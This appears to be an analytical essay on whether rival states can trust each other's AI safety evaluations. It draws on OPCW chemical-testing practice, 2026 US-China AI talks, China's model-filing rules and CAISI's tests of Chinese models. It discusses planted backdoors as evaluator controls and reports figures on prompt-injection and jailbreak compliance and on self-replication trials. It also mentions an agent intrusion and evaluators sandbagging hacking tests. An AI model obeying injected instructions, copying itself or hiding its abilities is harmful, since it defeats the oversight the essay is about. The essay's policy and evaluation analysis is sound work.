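If so, Lavrov presented a successful quality check as proof that the result was wrong. Üzümcü's explanation is much more convincing. The OPCW had used control samples since at least the 2003 exercise, whereas for Lavrov to be right, the OPCW must have concealed a finding that staff at two laboratories knew about.

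But outsiders can't easily check the explanation. The OPCW doesn't give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work, and it refused Russia's request to name them. This secrecy protects laboratories from pressure by governments. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) describes the awkward position it left Spiez in, since the laboratory could neither confirm nor deny what Lavrov had said.

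#### The vote on a joint inquiry

Russia had already objected to being left out. On April 4, with support from China and Iran, it asked the OPCW's Executive Council to approve a joint Russian-British investigation. Six members voted in favour, 15 voted against and 17 abstained.

The vote came eight days before the OPCW published its summary, so it can't have been a judgment on the chemical findings. Britain did not want to investigate a crime together with its main suspect, and Russia was unwilling to accept the results of an inquiry it had no part in. Both positions are understandable, and better laboratory work would not have reconciled them.

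The rules for splitting samples didn't help Russia either. Under these rules, inspectors give a portion of the sample to the state where they collect it, so that the state can check the result itself. In Salisbury that state was Britain, which was accusing Russia.

#### Chemistry and blame

| Question | What anyone established | Whether it settled the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Which chemical was it? | Four laboratories confirmed Britain's finding | Mostly, though Russia raised BZ |
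| Who could have made it? | The OPCW reported high purity, and Britain inferred a highly sophisticated laboratory | No, since more than one country has such laboratories |
| Who used it? | Britain blamed Russia, which denied it | No, and the OPCW made no finding |

Later tests supported the chemical finding. After two more people were poisoned in nearby Amesbury that summer, the OPCW sent samples to two laboratories, which found the same chemical as in Salisbury. Member states, including Russia, later agreed to put such agents under the treaty's controls. Wilson says in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the new controls took effect in June 2020 and cover the agent from Salisbury.

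The argument about blame continued. In July 2025, on the anniversary of Dawn Sturgess's death, the UK government still held Russia responsible in its *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Sturgess was one of the two people poisoned in Amesbury.

A state can therefore accept a test result and reject the conclusion that another state draws from it. The same would probably happen with AI. Two rivals might agree that a model can break into a power company's network and still disagree about whether its developer should have released it, or whether a government was responsible for an attack.

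### What an AI version would need

An international body could approve AI evaluators in much the same way and leave the testing to national institutes or private firms. It would need equivalents of the control sample, the blank and the unmarked vials.

- **Hidden reference models.** The body would plant faults in some models, for example by training one to write harmful code whenever a certain phrase appears. It would keep similar models without the fault. Evaluators would have to find the fault in the first kind and report nothing in the second.
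- **Coded submissions.** Evaluators would receive the developer's model and the reference models through the same interface, under code numbers.
- **Several evaluators for each model.** The body would choose at least two, ideally from states that distrust each other, and would not tell them who else was testing it.

The reference models would also help measure how good each evaluator is. The earlier comparison of one evaluator with several assumed that each would miss a hazard 20% of the time, but nobody knows the real figure. If an evaluator missed two of ten planted faults, its miss rate would appear to be 20%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The body would need to plant many faults, or run many rounds of testing, to grade evaluators reliably.

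An AI version could also avoid an argument like the one about BZ. Before each test, the body could publish an encrypted record of which models were controls and what faults they contained. Afterwards it could release the key, so that anyone could check its account against the original record. The OPCW could probably do something similar for its control samples.

The OPCW also has a useful precedent for protecting trade secrets. When inspectors analyse samples at a factory, they can use software that shows only chemicals relevant to the treaty. Gregg says that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of the American AI institute, developed the software for the OPCW. The OPCW acknowledges that chemists using it may not learn everything about what is in the sample. An AI developer could ask for a similar limit on what evaluators see, and the evaluators would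 have the same reason to worry about what was hidden.

### Why it would be harder than testing chemicals

A frontier model is difficult to disguise. Evaluators could ask it who made it, and even if it did not answer, its style, speed and knowledge might identify it. The OPCW makes its controls from material similar to the real sample. The equivalent for AI is a reference model about as capable as the one under test, which would be very expensive to train from scratch. Developers could plant faults in copies of their own models instead, but they would then know which faults the evaluators were meant to find.

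Planted faults may also be poor practice for finding real ones. The thiodiglycol a chemist adds to a test sample is the same compound that mustard gas leaves behind, but a fault deliberately trained into a model may be much easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. An evaluator that scores well on planted faults could therefore still miss a dangerous fault that nobody planted.

Chemists also have an agreed list of what to look for. The OPCW's database holds data on thousands of compounds, and member states approve each addition. A sample either contains a banned chemical at a concentration that laboratories have to report, or it does not. States have no such list of dangerous abilities in AI models. They would have to agree on the questions, the test harness and the score that counts as dangerous before two evaluators could confirm each other's findings.

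The biggest practical problem is that an evaluator could copy the model. A chemical laboratory receives a small portion of a sample, uses some of it, and has to return the rest. It may learn something secret, but the sample doesn't enable it to run a chemical factory. Any working copy of a model, however, is the whole product, and an evaluator that returns one may have kept another. Secure enclaves might let several evaluators test a model without being able to take it, if they and the developer trust the chip makers. Evaluators could also test the model over the internet, but the developer would see their questions and could probably work out who was asking. Given the Senate's decision on chemical samples, Washington is unlikely to let a frontier model go to a laboratory in Beijing.

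The OPCW's members have also agreed by treaty to admit inspectors and to let the director-general choose the laboratories. No treaty gives an international body similar rights over AI models, and the joint tests by AI institutes have so far not included China.

Proficiency tests could start without a treaty, because they can be run without access to anyone's secret model. A body that both sides tolerate could plant faults in a model with public weights, send it to evaluators in the United States, China and Europe, and publish each evaluator's grade. No government would have to act on the grades. But if a Chinese evaluator found every fault and an American one missed half, Washington would struggle to keep calling the Chinese evaluator incompetent. It could still call the evaluator dishonest, as Moscow might call any laboratory that helped Britain.

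## What the United States and China have agreed on testing

The United States and China have no AI treaty comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. In November the American side said it also expected to compare methods for testing models before release. Neither government has announced that it will act on the other's test results.

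### The September agreement

U.S. and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives almost the same terms. The main difference is that the White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while Xinhua kept to "AI".

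The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* relays a statement from China's commerce ministry that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead those talks, would set it up. According to the ministry, they had already held a first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first, but the ministry's version fits better with the White House's mention of a "next" exchange. He Lifeng and Bessent are both economic officials, so a serious discussion of testing would need other people to take part.

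The incident channel still lacks basic rules. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who the contacts on each side would be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff, whom Triolo thinks existing AI safety institutions could supply.

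An incident warning requires less trust than a safety certificate. If Washington tells Beijing that an American agent has broken into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing can check the hospital's records, and Washington has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story. It would be much harder for Beijing to establish whether the break-in was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under attack.

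### Comparing methods is not accepting results

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest either government has come to an agreement on testing, but it was an expectation stated only by the American side.

Even a successful exchange would leave a long way to go before either country relied on the other's tests.

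| Step | What each side has to do | Where things stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss risks | Describe what worries it | Agreed, and begun |
| Report incidents | Admit to some of its own failures | Agreed in principle, details unsettled |
| Compare testing methods | Explain how it tests | Expected by the American side |
| Test the same model and compare scores | Share questions, settings and results | Not announced |
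| Accept the other's result | Act without repeating the test | Not announced |

A government can adopt a rival's test method because it thinks the method is good, and then use it to check the rival's claims. If it accepts the rival's results instead, it gives up that check. Two countries could therefore use the same tests for years without either accepting the other's results.

Comparing methods could still be useful. The o1 tests showed that even the American and British institutes can rank the same model differently when they use different hacking challenges. Chinese and American evaluators could discuss how many attempts to give a model, how to score cheating, and how to tell whether a model is treating a prompt as a test, all without sharing secret questions. However, the ten-member network of institutes has already published guidance on much of this. Neither government will want to share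 the details that only governments know, such as which answers would really help someone build a weapon.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Earlier that day Trump had told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In their meeting, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports this in one sentence and doesn't mention testing.

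The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted people involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Testing a model before release could not verify compliance, because it would show what the model can do, not whether commanders had let it make the decisions.

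Trump also sounded more open to rules after the meeting than before it. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. He could accept limits agreed between the two countries and still reject a world regulator, so this doesn't necessarily contradict his speech. But he gave no details that a developer or evaluator could act on.

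The two governments were also in a dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that on November 16 Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The article says the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, which is weaker than the September announcements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements.

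Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, VOA reported.

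### How China approves models at home

China already requires something like an approved evaluation. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public in China a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of March 2025, companies had done so for 346 services. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. European law has the same gap for models used only internally.

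A technical document from February 2024 explains what the assessment involves. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The document came from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and lists 31 risks. The company has to:

1. Build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and update it regularly.
2. Put at least 1,000 of them to the model and have people check the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. Automated checks have to reach the same level.
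3. Ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. Ask at least 300 questions that it should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history. It may refuse no more than 5%.

Without the last test, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The test also lets the system measure both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals, which American and European rules don't require in this form.

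The company may run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Officials also question the model before accepting a filing, so the company's assessment alone is not enough. The system is stricter than California's or Illinois's in that a company that fails cannot legally launch the service.

But most of the 31 risks have little to do with catastrophe. They include political content that breaches "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. An American official who read a filing would therefore learn little about the dangers that most worry the US government, even if the official trusted the Chinese regulator completely.

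#### Testing for severe risks

Chinese researchers do test for those dangers, mostly outside the filing system. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory's accompanying test report covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication.

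The framework sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and limited release, and developers should stop developing or deploying those in the red zone. American developers' safety policies are similar, and many also match safeguards to measured abilities. An American evaluator would recognise most of the framework, so the two countries' experts probably disagree less about what to test than their governments' speeches suggest. However, the framework is voluntary, and a red result would not by itself trigger a government order.

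China created a network to deal with foreign institutes, rather than a single testing body like Britain's. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities and research institutes such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. Its members can test models, but the association serves more as China's representative abroad than as a regulator. To exchange results, Washington would have to decide whether to approach the association, one of its members, or the internet regulator, which can keep a service off the market.

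#### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Liu favours shared terms for describing risks, without either country sharing its models' parameters. This seems achievable. Evaluators could agree, for example, on what a model must do to count as able to copy itself. Each country could then test its own models and report the results in terms the other understood, though the other would still have to decide whether to believe the report.

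The Chinese government wants a more international arrangement than Trump does. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Xi has also promoted open-source AI, arguing in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

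A body based in Shanghai would probably face the same suspicion in Washington that an American company faces in Beijing, unless several countries appointed its managers and chose its test material. Even then, the American government, which has just rejected "globalist regulation", seems unlikely to join.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have tested American models without waiting for an agreement. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai used the same test on an American and a Chinese model to see whether each could start a working copy of itself on a computer. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in 90%, which is the worse result for safety. The researchers gave both models the software tools they needed and access to their own files, so the results don't show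 that either could escape from a secure system.

The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 report also covered models from both countries and put none of them in the red zone. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for hacking. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a public platform to monitor risks from the models of 15 developers, including American ones.

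These evaluators worked with public weights or ordinary access over the internet. They didn't have the kind of access METR had to unreleased models at Anthropic, and no known agreement gives it to a Chinese evaluator. Their reports also don't determine whether an American model may be sold in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so they have no reason to go through the filing process.

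### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The American institute published its first large comparison in September 2025, while it was still called CAISI. It tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also reported large differences in security:

- Attackers can hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions of this kind.
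- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many statements that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

Later evaluations covered newer models.

| Date | Model | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
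| November 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American models |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas, with nine benchmarks | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Hacking, jointly with the British institute | Significantly below the newest frontier models |

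CAISI (2026) combined scores from several subjects to get its eight-month figure. According to Digital Today (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well in April 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, in August 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) lists mathematics, software engineering and natural science as the model's strongest subjects. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore give a shorter or longer lag.

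In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI said that more Chinese companies were producing leading models. CAISI could have left this out if it were interested only in flattering American developers.

UK AISI and CAISI may have had to share test material with Moonshot to test Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model's weights as due for release by July 27, so the two institutes seem to have finished testing before they could download them. If they used Moonshot's own service, they had to send it their hacking tasks.

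#### Whether to believe these results

Part of the gap in safeguards in the 2025 comparison may come from how developers release their models, because a company that serves a model itself can add filters that a downloadable model lacks. CAISI partly dealt with this by including gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused the institute of turning open science into a security scare. His complaint has some force against the way officials presented the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sounded promotional when he announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

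The political questions are the hardest part of an evaluation for another state to accept. Contradicting the official line on sensitive subjects counts against a model in China's filing process, while repeating it counts against a model in CAISI's test, so a developer can hardly satisfy both, however honest the evaluators are. Hacking and biological weapons are more promising subjects for shared tests, because both governments would regard the same abilities as dangerous in the wrong hands.

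DeepSeek's public weights make the technical results easier to believe. A laboratory in Beijing can download the same model, try the same published trick and count how often the model complies. It doesn't have to trust CAISI for those results, but it can't repeat tests whose questions CAISI keeps secret.

When several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, China's foreign ministry opposed the "politicising" of trade and technology. After Shenzhen, Bessent gave it more reason to suspect American motives by calling Chinese models "dangerous" and claiming that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That can't be true as stated, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He may have meant deliberate attacks by criminals, who can find a downloadable model with weak safeguards useful even if it isn't the most capable. But Bessent leads the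 American side of the dialogue, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether he would welcome a test that found a Chinese model safe.

Test results have had limited influence in Washington too. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up or might win. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," she writes. People she met in Washington wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how large. If Americans discount reassuring results from their own government's institute, they would presumably discount those from a Chinese one even more.

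### How much distrust weakens a test

A calculation shows how much a rival's suspicion matters. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that a new American model is dangerous, and an honest test passes 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe, so the test would pass 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. A model that passed would therefore have a 20 in 740 chance of being dangerous, or 2.7%.

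Suppose Beijing also thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is captured and passes everything. A dangerous model then has a 55% chance of passing (half of 10% plus half of 100%), and a safe one has a 95% chance. Of the same 1,000 models, 110 dangerous ones and 760 safe ones would pass. Beijing would learn much less from a pass, even though the test itself is as good as before, because a pass would lower its estimate of the risk only to 110 out of 870, or 12.6%.

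Adding evaluators helps if Beijing has the same doubts about each one and their errors and loyalties are independent. Having one company repeat the test doesn't help in the same way, because a captured company would be compromised in every test.

| Number of passes | Risk left if separate evaluators give them | Risk left if one company gives them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 12.2% |
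| 3 | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 13.1% |

Four evaluators that Beijing distrusts are together about as convincing as one it trusts. Four passes from a single company are slightly less convincing than one pass. An honest evaluator would occasionally fail a safe model by mistake, so an unbroken run of passes makes capture look more likely. After four passes, Beijing's suspicion of capture rises from 50% to 66%. If the passes continued long enough, the estimated risk would climb back to 20%.

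Four American firms might not count as four independent evaluators. They could all depend on the same developers for access, and Washington could give them all the same order. To Beijing, an evaluator from Singapore or Brazil might add more than a second one from California, even if it was less skilled.

In this calculation, Beijing has more reason to believe a reported failure than a reported pass. An evaluator that passes everything never reports a failure, so a failure must have come from an honest test. It would raise Beijing's estimate from 20% to 69%, the same increase as if Beijing trusted the evaluator completely. METR's finding that Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration is believable for the same reason.

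The opposite applies to CAISI's tests of Chinese models. If Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that CAISI would call any Chinese model dangerous, a bad result raises its estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 30%, but a clean result would be fully convincing. A government that wants its rival to take its evaluations seriously should therefore publish results that don't suit it, and CAISI can't do that while the administration bars it from publishing assessments.

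The 50% figure is only an example, and real suspicion would vary by subject. A real captured evaluator would also be more careful than the one described here. It might fail a few minor products to look honest and falsely pass only the models that matter, so a failing result would be weak evidence that its other results were honest.

### When a rival might accept one company's tests anyway

The Chinese government could rely on an American company's AI safety evaluations without fully trusting the company, much as American buyers and regulators accept toy tests from laboratories in China.

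The most obvious reason for Chinese developers to hire an American testing company is access to a market, which is also why Chinese borrowers paid for American credit ratings. Beijing would only need to let them hire the company, not endorse it. The incentive is much weaker for the leading American developers, which don't sell their models in China and so would gain little from a certificate that satisfies Chinese buyers.

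A company could also test models with public weights and publish its questions, scoring code and settings. A Chinese laboratory could then rerun a random sample, such as one test in ten, instead of every test. The company would know that a false pass might be discovered.

Beijing could send observers to secret tests. They could watch, choose some of the questions and add a model with a planted fault, much as chemical weapons inspectors use unmarked control samples. In the example above, Beijing's suspicion of capture would have to fall from 50% to about 10% for a single pass to bring the risk below 5%. Good observers might achieve this for a simple test with a fixed list of questions, but it would be harder for a long hacking exercise, where an evaluator can make a model look safe by not trying very hard.

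Some decisions are also too small to justify repeating the test. Once a model has passed the distrusted evaluator's test, a second test that Beijing fully trusts would prevent, on average, about 11% of the damage a dangerous model could cause (90% of 12.6%), ignoring false alarms. If the worst outcome is a $5 million loss, the second test saves about $570,000, so it isn't worth buying for $1 million. If the worst outcome is a $1 billion loss, it saves about $114 million. A company's own results may therefore be enough for a customer service chatbot, but a government would want its own test before letting the same model control a power grid.

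These arguments become weaker as models become more dangerous. Market access doesn't help if the developer of an unreleased frontier model has no plans to sell it in the rival's country. The evaluator can't publish its best questions on biological weapons. An observer close enough to catch cheating might also learn how to attack networks, and neither the United States nor China would want the other's officials present.

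Washington's conduct in 2026 gives Beijing another reason to refuse. In June an American order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models, and in September officials asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain, a close ally. An American evaluator that was honest and had promised to be independent could still be ordered not to tell China what it had found. The same problem would arise with a Chinese company, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

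A single company could also withdraw its service, as the credit rating agencies did in Russia in 2022. If China let an American evaluator decide which models its hospitals could use, the US government could delay those decisions in the next trade dispute. China has a strong reason to avoid that dependence, even if it thinks the evaluator is the best in the world.

Finally, a rival may worry less about the model than about the government that controls it. An honest test could show that an American model resists misuse by criminals, but Chinese officials would still worry about what the Pentagon might do with it. Huawei had the same problem in reverse. Inspectors in Banbury could study its code, but they could not rule out a future order from the Chinese government. Chinese officials could believe every result in an American company's report and still want China to build its own model as quickly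 as possible.
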